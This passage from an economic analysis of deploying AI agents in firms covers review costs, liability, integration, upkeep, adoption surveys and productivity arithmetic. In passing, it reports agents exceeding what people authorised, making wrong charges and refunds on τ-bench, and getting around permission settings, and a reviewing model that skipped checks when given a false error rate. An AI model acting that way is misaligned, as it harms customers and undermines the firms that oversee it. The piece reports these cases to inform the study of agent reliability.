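This supports the idea that checking absorbs gains, but it doesn't show how much. The survey covered AI of every kind, not agents specifically, recorded opinions rather than output, and didn't ask how long people spent checking. Most users did report getting more done. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports other ECB research in which users estimated that they saved a median of three hours a week. METR's first developer trial is a reason to be equally cautious about that figure and about workers' explanations of why they gained nothing.

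That trial also gives a rough measure of repair work. In Lijo's reanalysis, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after a colleague's review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference could easily be due to chance. Still, Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world in which the most common worry about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying results.

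### Liability and unattended use

The largest time savings come from not reviewing at all. Suppose that in the 60-minute task, briefing takes five minutes, review takes 15, and a failure nobody catches wastes 600. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would take about 20 minutes of human time per task with review, but less than six without it. Skipping review takes less time on average once the agent succeeds more than about 97% of the time. If an uncaught failure wastes 6,000 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 99.7% of the time.

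A firm may refuse to leave an agent unattended, even when doing so would cost less on average, because it would be responsible for the rare disaster. Peck reports that banks, for example, worry about hacks and about having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies that fear liability are "just stopping the activity". In several widely reported incidents in 2026, agents went beyond what people had authorised, which has made that caution easier to understand.

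A British Columbia tribunal confirmed in 2024 that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell customers, according to an American Bar Association article cited by Rabanser and colleagues. An agent that can issue refunds or move money exposes a company to larger claims than a chatbot that gives bad advice. Rabanser and colleagues examined rule-breaking on τ-bench and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

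The manager who approves unattended use also has little to gain personally from thousands of small savings and a lot to lose from one scandal. This can make a firm more cautious than its shareholders would want. But a bank can reasonably keep people involved when it can't estimate its worst loss. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

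*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms test agents repeatedly and set minimum results before the tests begin. It keeps measures such as rule compliance and attempted prohibited actions separate, so a high success rate can't make up for a dangerous failure. This would give a bank's risk managers stronger evidence than a vendor's demonstration. Tests can't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake, however.

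### Ways to check less

A firm can reduce review time without waiting for a perfect agent. The most direct way is to make errors easier to find. In Lijo's example, when the agent is wrong 10% of the time, cutting the average time to find an error from five minutes to one reduces checking from about 12 minutes to four. It also cuts the share of drafts that go out with an error from 0.85% to 0.17%. Bun's automatic tests made errors easier to find. The pump maker could have a program compare the amount, supplier and bank account on each invoice with its records, and hold back any payment that doesn't match.

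Narrowing the task also helps, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. The firm could hand over only the suppliers whose invoices the agent reliably gets right. It has to choose them carefully, though, because an agent can look reliable on some tasks by chance. Lijo considers an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. If a firm tries each task ten times and keeps those with at least nine successes, it will keep about 38% of them and believe that the agent succeeds on these 93% of the time, when the true rate is still 80%. Retesting the chosen tasks would reveal this.

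Once the agent has a good record on a narrow task, people can check a sample of its work. In an experiment by Lijo, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 short financial briefs with no wrong figures. If the briefs are treated as independent, that rules out an error rate above 2.1% with 95% confidence. Under the costs Lijo assumed, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the firm could have stopped reviewing every brief. Sampling is unlikely to catch the one-in-24,000 disaster, but a spending limit can cap the loss. If the pump maker lets the agent pay invoices under €500 and sends larger ones to a manager, no single wrong payment by the agent can cancel a year's savings.

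Better models also need less review, and an agent can do some of the reviewing. Lijo tested this by planting errors in 30% of the financial briefs he asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check. When the model was given the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it was told that only 3% of the briefs contained errors, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. The experiment involved one model with the costs written into its instructions, so other reviewing agents may behave differently. Still, a firm that uses one agent to check another needs people to check enough of the work to measure the error rate.

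## Putting an agent into production and keeping it working

The pump maker's pilot ran for three months in one office, with a clerk checking every entry before any money moved. Even if the pilot went well, the firm still has to connect the agent to its live systems, decide what the agent may do without asking, test it on kinds of invoice that never came up in the pilot, and make someone responsible for it. TechTarget, drawing on a Deloitte report, explains that many projects stall at this stage because a pilot, unlike a production system, can run with a small team, cleaner data and no connection to the rest of the business.

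In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of agents that got through this stage. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots with real users. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and their main survey results cover the 86 whose systems had reached a pilot or production. They found participants partly through their own professional networks and looked at agents that had made it this far, so the study can show how teams build agents that reach users, but not how many attempts fail.

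### From the pilot to live systems

Choosing the process takes mostly managers' time, but a poor choice wastes what the firm spends afterwards. The usual sign of a poor choice is a long list of agents and no change in the figures the firm cares about. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, interviewed executives at four companies that ranked near the top for agents in a Fortune survey, and two of the companies described this mistake. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents, until its chief information officer, Kim Basile, realised the count "wasn't telling me the true story". Salesforce, which sells agents as well as using them, went from hundreds of agents to a few that it strongly believed would bring specific benefits.

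The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the start. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and used the kinds of data that agents handle well. It is now putting agents into about ten areas. The best result so far is in sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of each load depends on the by-products in it. In six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The chief information officer, Bert Odinet, reports significant savings and plans to extend the agents to other lines. That is encouraging for the pump maker, but the $500 million is the amount customers owed, and another firm would need to know the saving and the cost of the system to learn much from the case.

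Next, the firm has to prepare its data for the agent. The pump maker may have the same supplier in its records three times, once with an old bank account, and some agreed price changes may exist only in a buyer's email. An experienced clerk knows which record to trust. Somebody has to write that knowledge down or correct the records, which mostly takes the time of the few people who know the answers. If the data is poorly prepared, an agent that did well in the pilot office may start making strange mistakes at a second site where people work differently.

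Connecting the agent to old software takes engineers' time. If other programs can't enter data into the accounting system, the pump maker must pay for a connector or have a clerk retype the agent's answers, which would lose much of the saving. In five of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, links to old systems, together with existing security and compliance rules, limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. Seventeen teams wrote their own software to run the agent instead of a ready-made framework, partly because it had to fit their company's systems. Two teams had started with a framework and replaced it before production, so a firm may have to discard some of the software it paid for in a pilot.

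Restricting an agent's permissions makes it safer but reduces the savings. Six of the teams let their agents read information but not change anything. One such agent writes bug reports and proposes a plan of action, which engineers carry out. This limits the damage from a mistake, but the engineers still have to do the last part of the job. Other teams let the agent make changes only in a copy of the live system, where software checks the result first. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could still get around the settings when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions. Work piles up waiting for approval if permissions are too tight, but a firm may not discover that they are too loose until the agent has opened or changed something it shouldn't have.

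Security and legal review takes specialists' time and, above all, delays deployment. In the survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. One healthcare team addressed this with a contract barring the model's supplier from training on its users' data. If a firm leaves the review until last, its lawyers may reject a system that already works. Only 17% of respondents ranked compliance and user trust as their biggest challenge, compared with 38% for technical performance, including reliability. But most respondents were technical people whose agents were already in use, so the survey would have missed teams whose lawyers had stopped their projects.

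### Testing, handover and ownership

Most firms have no ready-made test like the pump maker's old invoices. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test cases with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring the live system and comparing versions given to different users. Some test sets took months to build because experts had to collect examples and label them by hand. Without a test set, a team can discover failures very late. The team behind an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment learns of some mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

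Handing the work to the agent means training the clerks, agreeing which cases come back to them and keeping enough skill in the office to take over if the agent stops. Signs of a bad handover include clerks quietly redoing the agent's work and a firm cutting staff too early, then needing them back. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI*, which draws on more than 50 agent projects that the consulting firm led, reports that some companies have rehired people where agents failed.

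Finally, the agent needs an owner, and part of that person's salary goes to looking after it. If a big supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the agent starts setting them aside, the owner should notice within a day. Without an owner, the company may not find out until the supplier calls to complain. The owner should also track what the agent costs and what it achieves. Peck describes a private dinner where one participant had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved.

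### How much freedom deployed agents get

Agents in live use had much less freedom than the ones in demonstrations. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It can decide how to carry out each task but can't change the sequence. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

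Errors add up over successive steps, which explains this caution. An agent that is 95% accurate at each step has a 77% chance of completing five steps without a mistake, but a 36% chance of completing 20. Stopping the agent early lets a person correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. But each stop takes some of that person's time, so a firm that improves reliability this way gives up part of the productivity gain.

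People also did most of the checking. About 74% of respondents used human reviewers to evaluate their agents, and 52% used another language model, often alongside people. But only 31 people answered that question, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share using human reviewers could have been from about 57% to 86%.

In the same survey, four in five teams had built their agent to raise productivity, yet only 39% had compared it with existing software or with people doing the work. Some had nothing sensible to compare it with, because the old process was a mixture of people, programs and paperwork. Others measured how long a request took from start to finish, and said that their agents were ten times as fast as people. Part of that difference is time the request would have spent waiting for a person. If an agent answers in five minutes a request that would have waited until the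 afternoon for a nurse, the patient gets the answer several hours sooner, but the nurse may save only 20 minutes of work.

Some of the companies that Lazzaro interviewed have started to measure more than speed. Freeport-McMoRan sets specific targets for each process. Adobe rebuilt an internal help desk for more than 30,000 employees around agents, and looked beyond how many requests the agents closed and how fast. Toni Vanwinkle, who helps lead Adobe's work on AI, wants to know whether the time saved helped the company sell faster or win a client.

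The agents in the interviews ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now well out of date. Better models make a ten-step limit less necessary, so teams may allow more steps today. Pan and colleagues still expect some of the human involvement to last, because teams had designed it in deliberately. A better model also doesn't change who is responsible for a wrong payment.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

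In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The figure covered generative AI tools that companies had bought or built for a specific task, only some of which were agents.

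The report's numbers don't support the headline. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into production. The 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who examined the report in detail, points out that the success rate among those that did was 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. That figure is also a share of organisations rather than pilots, so a company that tried ten tools and kept one could count as a success.

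MIT NANDA counted a tool as successful if users or executives had reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Elsewhere it describes the successful 5% as the tools that reached production, and as the pilots that were bringing in millions. Marketing AI Institute criticises another version of the test, which looked for a financial return after six months. A tool on course to pay for itself in its second year could fail that test.

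The sample was also small. Ramel (2025) lists 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly known projects. The article that made the claim famous, Fortune (2025), gave figures of 150 interviews and 350 employees. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complains that the chart behind the 5% doesn't explain its sample sizes. Wiblin thinks the 5% is based on the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 16%. If ten of the 52 had run pilots, three successes would be compatible with a success rate from 7% to 65%.

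MIT NANDA also had a stake in its conclusion. It concluded that existing tools fail because they don't learn or remember, and recommended agent systems that do, naming its own project among them. Wiblin found that all four authors were working on such systems. A second article in Fortune (2025) raised the same concern but found no sign that the project had skewed its survey. Wiblin, however, overstates the tools' success in concluding that a quarter of the specialised ones quickly turned a profit. A tool would have counted towards that quarter if an executive had said only that people were getting more done.

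A failure rate of 75% would not be unusual for company software projects. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites studies of IT projects that found failure rates of 61% and 84%, although those figures also depend on what counts as failure. Some pilots should also be stopped. According to CFO Brew (2026), the consulting firm PwC tested several AI tools for making slides (not agents), found that they couldn't match its analysts, and decided against a rollout. That would count as a failed pilot in a simple tally, but it saved PwC from paying for a tool that didn't help.

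Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share of a year earlier, though these were uses that companies had prioritised. Only one project in four was achieving the return its company had expected on growth. S&P Global (2025) reported that 60% of organisations investing in AI had implemented generative AI by late 2024, which could include an ordinary chatbot subscription. Neither survey reports agents separately, and both predate the models of 2026.

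### What an agent costs to run

Once an agent is live, the firm pays for it every month. Suppliers charge for models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and an agent uses tokens each time it reads a file, calls a tool or tries again after an error. Researchers who studied Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents found a rise in merged pull requests, but warned that token spending in a large organisation can reach millions of dollars a year. A company that misjudges who is using the agents and what effect the agents have could spend that money without getting more done.

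Such a bill can still be small per person when many people share it. A hypothetical annual bill of $5 million shared among 20,000 engineers is $250 each, which a productivity gain of well under 1% would cover. But some people use far more AI than others. The Bun rewrite, led by one engineer, used about $165,000 worth of AI in 11 days.

How much running costs matter also depends on the pay of the people whose time an agent saves. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered these costs negligible beside the pay of the medical professionals and senior engineers their agents helped. At the pump maker, the six minutes a clerk spends on an invoice cost only €4 at €40 an hour, so model charges of 50 cents an invoice would take a noticeable share of any saving.

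Monitoring takes people's time. Some of the teams had a second model score every answer, then had experts read the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. This monitoring is separate from reviewing each piece of work, and it continues even when the agent does well enough for the firm to stop reviewing everything.

The firm also has to re-test the agent whenever something around it changes, such as a tax rule, an approval procedure or the model it runs on. Changing the model can cause problems because a team's instructions and tests come to depend on how one model behaves. Pan and colleagues found that switching to a newer model could break a working agent, so some teams kept old models running beside the new ones. Many teams also avoided training a model on their own data, partly because they would have had to pay for the training again with each new version. A firm that rents its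 model eventually has to switch, because suppliers withdraw old versions.

Suppose a new model would cut an agent's accuracy from 95% to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the firm would need to test each model on a separate sample of about 430 cases. The pump maker could run 430 old invoices overnight and have a program compare the entries. But if an expert had to spend ten minutes judging each result, testing the new model would take about 72 hours of expert time, and the firm would have to do it again with the next model.

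The agent's instructions also tend to grow. About 12% of the deployed agents in the survey had standing instructions of more than 10,000 tokens, and interviews suggested that long ones had built up as teams added exceptions and rules. The agent processes these instructions with every request, which raises the cost, and a rule written for one supplier may change how the agent treats another.

### Upkeep of code that agents write

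Agents can make software cheaper to write, but it still has to be maintained. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by Barry Boehm that put maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software. At that ratio, if the pump maker would pay programmers €10,000 to write a program that schedules its machine repairs, maintaining the program would cost about another €23,000. If an agent writes it for €1,000 and maintenance costs the same as before, the cost of writing it falls by 90%, but the total cost falls by only 27%.

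Software may become harder to maintain when agents help write it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Cursor was then becoming an agent that could edit many files by itself. The projects that adopted it added code much faster for two months, and then the gain disappeared. Two signs of harder maintenance persisted: a 30% rise in warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults, and a 42% rise in code complexity, a measure of how tangled the logic is.

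Most of that rise came from the projects getting bigger. After allowing for size and pace, He and colleagues found no detectable effect of Cursor on warnings and about a 9% increase in complexity. More complex code slowed later work, but by their estimate complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so it probably wasn't the main reason the gain faded. They think many developers likely became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. The typical project had only three contributors, who could drop a tool whenever they liked, and the models were much weaker than today's. The study is therefore better evidence that an early gain can fade than of how much upkeep a company should expect.

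A more direct test is whether agent-written code makes the next task harder. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real programs and had agents write replacements that passed the existing tests. They then gave an agent the next task twice, once with the agent-written code and once with the original human code. The success rate was usually lower with the agent-written code, by as much as 13.1 percentage points, although it was equal or higher in a few combinations of model and test. Standard measures such as complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors explained more of it. The 42% rise in complexity is therefore a doubtful guide to maintenance costs. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may write code that is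 easier to build on.

Some of the trouble arises simply because agents build on code that is already broken. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) introduced *SWE-Maintain*, a set of 100 three-stage maintenance jobs in which agents build on their own earlier changes. In two-thirds of cases, the agent inherited a program that already failed earlier tests. A firm can avoid much of this by refusing to merge code until every existing test passes, as Sumner did with Bun.

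Evidence from live projects is less worrying. Rahman and colleagues tracked 854,139 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and ran 88 analyses. Almost none found that code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub's Copilot, needed changing sooner than human code. For Devin, which works unsupervised, the result depended on the method, and comparisons within the same project found no difference. Code can also go unchanged for bad reasons, for example because nobody uses it or people are afraid to change it.

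*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that files written by agents received less maintenance than files written by people, but that human developers did about 83% of it. If a company lets agents write more code than its programmers can maintain, those programmers will have to spend more time on maintenance later.

### An illustrative three-year budget

This budget uses invented numbers that follow the earlier pump maker example. Clerks spend six minutes on each of 2,000 invoices a month. The agent cuts that to three minutes, including review, which frees 100 hours a month, worth €4,000 at €40 an hour. Model charges of 50 cents an invoice come to €1,000 a month. On these figures, the agent saves a net €3,000 a month from the first day, and the pilot looks like an easy decision.

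Going live costs €60,000: €12,000 to prepare the data, €25,000 to connect the accounting system, €8,000 for permissions and for security and legal review, €7,000 to build a test set, and €8,000 to train the clerks. This work takes six months, during which the agent saves nothing. After that, upkeep costs €1,000 a month: €400 for ten hours of monitoring, €400 for repairing connections when other software changes, and €200 set aside for re-testing.

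| Over three years | Model charges only | With integration | With integration and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in live use | 36 | 30 | 30 |
| Staff time saved | €144,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Model charges | −€36,000 | −€30,000 | −€30,000 |
| Integration | – | −€60,000 | −€60,000 |
| Upkeep | – | – | −€30,000 |
| Result | €108,000 | €30,000 | €0 |
| Breaks even | At once | Month 26 | Month 36 |

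The agent that seemed to earn €108,000 only just pays for itself by the end of the third year. Some companies would accept that. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve*, published in August 2026, reports that large firms are raising their spending on AI of all kinds even though it takes five to six years to pay back. A small manufacturer may not be able to wait that long, and over six years it would probably have to change the agent's model several times.

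The next table shows what happens if one assumption turns out 25% worse and the others stay the same.

| Assumption that is 25% worse | Result after three years | Breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staff time saved | −€30,000 | Month 66 |
| Integration cost | −€15,000 | Month 44 |
| Model charges | −€7,500 | Month 41 |
| Upkeep | −€7,500 | Month 41 |
| Time needed to go live | −€3,000 | Month 38 |

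The value of the time saved matters most, and it is also the number the firm is least likely to know. The 100 hours are spread across several clerks and add up to less than two-thirds of a full-time job, so the firm can't simply cut a post. If the clerks put only half of the freed time to good use, the saving is worth €2,000 a month, which exactly covers model charges and upkeep, so the firm never recovers the €60,000.

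Cheaper models would help less than higher volume. Even a free model would improve the result after three years by only €30,000. Doubling the number of invoices would improve it by €90,000 and bring the break-even point forward to month 18, provided that integration and upkeep costs stayed the same. This is why it made sense for Freeport-McMoRan to look for high volume. A second agent that used the same connection to the accounting system would also cost less to put into production than the first.

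The budget leaves out rare, costly errors, which could change the result in either direction. How the clerks use the freed time is easier to check. The pump maker could have those in the pilot office record it before committing to spend the €60,000.

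## Measuring how much work agents actually do

An agent can pay for itself and still barely change a firm's productivity if it does only a tiny share of the firm's work. Few surveys measure that share. Most record whether a firm uses AI of any kind, and their estimates of adoption range from about a fifth of firms to nearly nine in ten.

### Why adoption figures disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note published in April, compares three American surveys from late 2025: the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, a household survey, and the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. The table below also includes an employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), payment records from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), and a McKinsey figure cited by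 the vendor Digital Applied (2026).

| Result | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks (Census Bureau) | December 2025 |
| 32% | The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 |
| Over 50% | Businesses paying for an AI product, in data from the company Ramp | September 2026 |
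| 78% | Firms using any of seven AI technologies, according to executives, weighted by employment | November 2025 |
| 88% | Organisations using AI in at least one function (McKinsey) | November 2025 |

Weighting firms by employment matters because most firms are small but most people work for large ones, which use AI more. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth has 910. If only the largest uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of employees work for a firm that does.

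Allen thought sampling and weighting probably explained most of the difference between the surveys. The employment-weighted Census figure, published a month later, suggests that these factors explain much less. Weighting raises the Census result from 18% to 32%, still 46 percentage points below the executives' 78%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what counts as AI. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. The Census Bureau asked a single question about "Artificial Intelligence", with a few examples. A manager who thinks of AI as ChatGPT might answer no to the Census Bureau but yes to the Atlanta Fed, because its list brings to mind the factory's inspection cameras. Counting only firms that use large language models reduces the Atlanta Fed's figure from 78% to 54%.

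The surveys also differ in who answers them. Executives may know more about their firm's AI than whoever fills in the Census form, on which about one in ten respondents answered "do not know". But Allen notes that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

Measured AI use can depend heavily on how the Census question is worded. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". About 10% of firms said yes in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group. The bureau then asked whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", and the first result was 17%. In manufacturing, the rate more than doubled. If the pump maker had been using AI only to write advertisements, its answer could have changed from no to yes even though its use of AI had not changed.

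The Census Bureau changed the wording of its survey question again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new name has made little difference to the results so far. In Kent Applied's tabulation of the Census data, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% of firms reported using AI in the last survey with the old wording and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November. The Census figure a year earlier was 17%.

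Most of these measures count a firm as an AI user even if very few people there use AI. McKinsey's 88% includes firms that use it in only one function. Ramp's index includes any firm that pays for AI, although it misses free tools and AI built into other software. Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, started asking about the extent of use in June 2026. It found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI, but only 10% of those used it extensively, or 3.5% of all firms of that size. Large firms were often unsure how much they used it, so the true share could be higher.

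### What firms use AI for

The Census Bureau added detailed questions to its survey between November 2025 and early 2026, and about 117,000 businesses answered them. The response rate was only about 10%, so the results could be biased if firms interested in AI were more likely to reply.

Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. The bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer.

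Bonney and colleagues also looked at what workers did with generative AI. The most common task was writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). An ordinary chatbot can do all three, so these answers provide little information about agents. They also suggest that much of the AI use in official figures is people getting help with a document.

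Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. Some employees use it at firms that don't count themselves as users. The reverse also happens, for example when a firm has an automated system on its website that no employee works with.

Two-thirds of firms using AI said it helped people with tasks but didn't replace any or create new ones. Among those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

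### How many firms use agents

The Census Bureau has no headline figure for agents. Its regular AI question used to list "virtual agents" as one example of AI, and now mentions virtual agents for customer service. A shop with a chatbot and an insurer whose agents process every claim would both answer yes. The ONS asks about six categories of AI technology, including language models and robotics, but has no category for agents either.

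The British science ministry, DSIT, measured agent use in its *AI Adoption Research*, for which it commissioned interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agents. That comes to about 1% of all British businesses. Technopolis Group, which helped carry out the survey, lists agents as the least used AI technology. Agents have improved so much since then that the 1% is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring growth.

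Private surveys give much higher figures. According to Digital Applied, 23% of organisations in McKinsey's 2025 survey were scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% were doing so in any single function. It also cites a survey by the research company Gartner in which 17% of chief information officers had deployed agents. These figures don't show how much work the agents do, because "scaling" and "deployed" could mean anything from one agent in one office to mass use.

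### What Codex records show

Usage records don't depend on what people remember or what they think counts as AI. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed usage records from Codex, OpenAI's agent, which people use mostly for programming but increasingly for office work. They compared people with personal accounts, people with employer accounts, and OpenAI's own staff.

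OpenAI sells Codex, and all six authors worked for the company or were paid by it. OpenAI gains if customers think others are using agents more than they are, and outsiders can't check the records. Still, some of the results are much less flattering to Codex than a sales pitch would be.

| Measure, June 2026 | Personal accounts | Employer accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
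| Codex's share of all text generated by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill (saved instructions) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows show that agents produced nearly two-thirds of the AI output on employer accounts, measured in tokens, but about five in six people using those accounts hadn't opened Codex in the past month. Agents generate a lot of text as they work through a task, so a few heavy users can account for most of the total. Among engineers with employer accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. In legal jobs, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

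These records don't cleanly separate chatbot use from agent use. About 40% of exchanges with Codex involved no outside tool, while 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT used one. But the study leaves out rival agents such as Claude Code, so it understates how many people at these companies use an agent of some kind.

The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and users gave it longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of users with personal accounts made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did.

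That increase doesn't mean that Codex was doing a quarter of its users' work, because a user needed only one long request in a month to be counted, however many short ones they made. A language model estimated the task lengths, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating the estimates as directional rather than exact. The figures also count requests whether or not the agent succeeded.

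The study also measured how long agents ran. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex ran it for 2.5 hours in total. The heaviest 1% recently averaged about 71 hours a day or more, equivalent to about three agents running 24 hours a day. Outside OpenAI, running times were much lower, and the typical user used Codex only occasionally.

An agent's running time does not measure how much labour it saves. An agent might spend two hours on something a person could do in ten minutes, or ten minutes on something that would take a person two days. The amount of text generated is no better a measure. The median employee in OpenAI's legal department generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not mean the department did 13 times as much legal work.

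OpenAI's staff also have no limits on use, get training, and share working methods. Johnston and colleagues say these employees don't represent the typical organisation, but offer them as a view of what might happen elsewhere once the obstacles are gone. The spread of Codex in functions such as legal and recruiting supports that idea. Its share of AI output there went from roughly 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide effort to get people to use it. So use can spread very fast when a company has the access, the training and the will. It is much less certain that an ordinary manufacturer could do the same, since it would first have to connect the agent to its old systems.

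### Leading firms and typical firms

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) ranked the company's business customers each month by output tokens per active user. It compared the top 10%, which it called "frontier firms", with "typical firms", those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many by June.

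Some gap was inevitable, because OpenAI picked the leading firms by the same measure it used to compare them. The growth of the gap is more informative, but very few people could account for it. At a firm with 100 users who each generate as much text as a user at a typical firm, five could start running agents all day and generate 147 times as much. The firm's average would then rise to 8.3 times the typical level, even though the other 95 users had changed nothing.

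Leading firms also did more to fit agents into their work. Each week, 21% of their active users used plugins, which can connect an agent to company data and applications, compared with 9% at typical firms. For skills, the figures were 19% and 3%. Integration may lead to heavier use, but heavy users also have more reason to set up these connections. Even at leading firms, about four in five active users used no plugins in a given week.

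OpenAI reports that the number of people using Codex each week has grown 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering since February. A department that went from one user to 108 would also show 108-fold growth, so the higher legal figure doesn't mean that lawyers use agents more than engineers do.

OpenAI recommends that other companies close the gap by using agents more widely, which would also increase its own sales. But using more tokens costs money, so to show that typical firms should follow the leaders, OpenAI would need evidence that the leaders produce more with the same resources.

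### How a large saving becomes a small gain

A simple multiplication shows how agents can save a lot of time on some tasks and hardly affect a firm's output:

*productivity gain ≈ share of working hours that agents suit × share of those hours for which people use them × time saved × share of freed time that becomes output*

Suppose agents suit 20% of the work at the pump maker, and staff use them for 30% of that work. The agents cut the time this takes by 40%, and half of the freed time goes into extra output. The gain is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.2%.

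In a 40-hour week, the average employee has eight hours of work suitable for agents and gives them tasks that would take 2.4 hours by hand. This frees 58 minutes, 29 of which are spent producing extra output.

These assumptions are not especially pessimistic. With a 40% saving, tasks that would have taken an employee 2.4 hours take just over 1.4 hours. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI of all kinds for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The example therefore assumes that every employee, including those who assemble pumps, spends about as much time with agents as executives spend with all forms of AI.

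The next table changes one assumption at a time, then all four together.

| Assumption | Starting value | New value | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | – | – | 1.2% |
| Share of hours that agents suit | 20% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Share of those hours for which people use them | 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Time saved | 40% | 70% | 2.1% |
| Share of freed time that becomes output | 50% | 90% | 2.2% |
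| All four changes | – | – | 28% |

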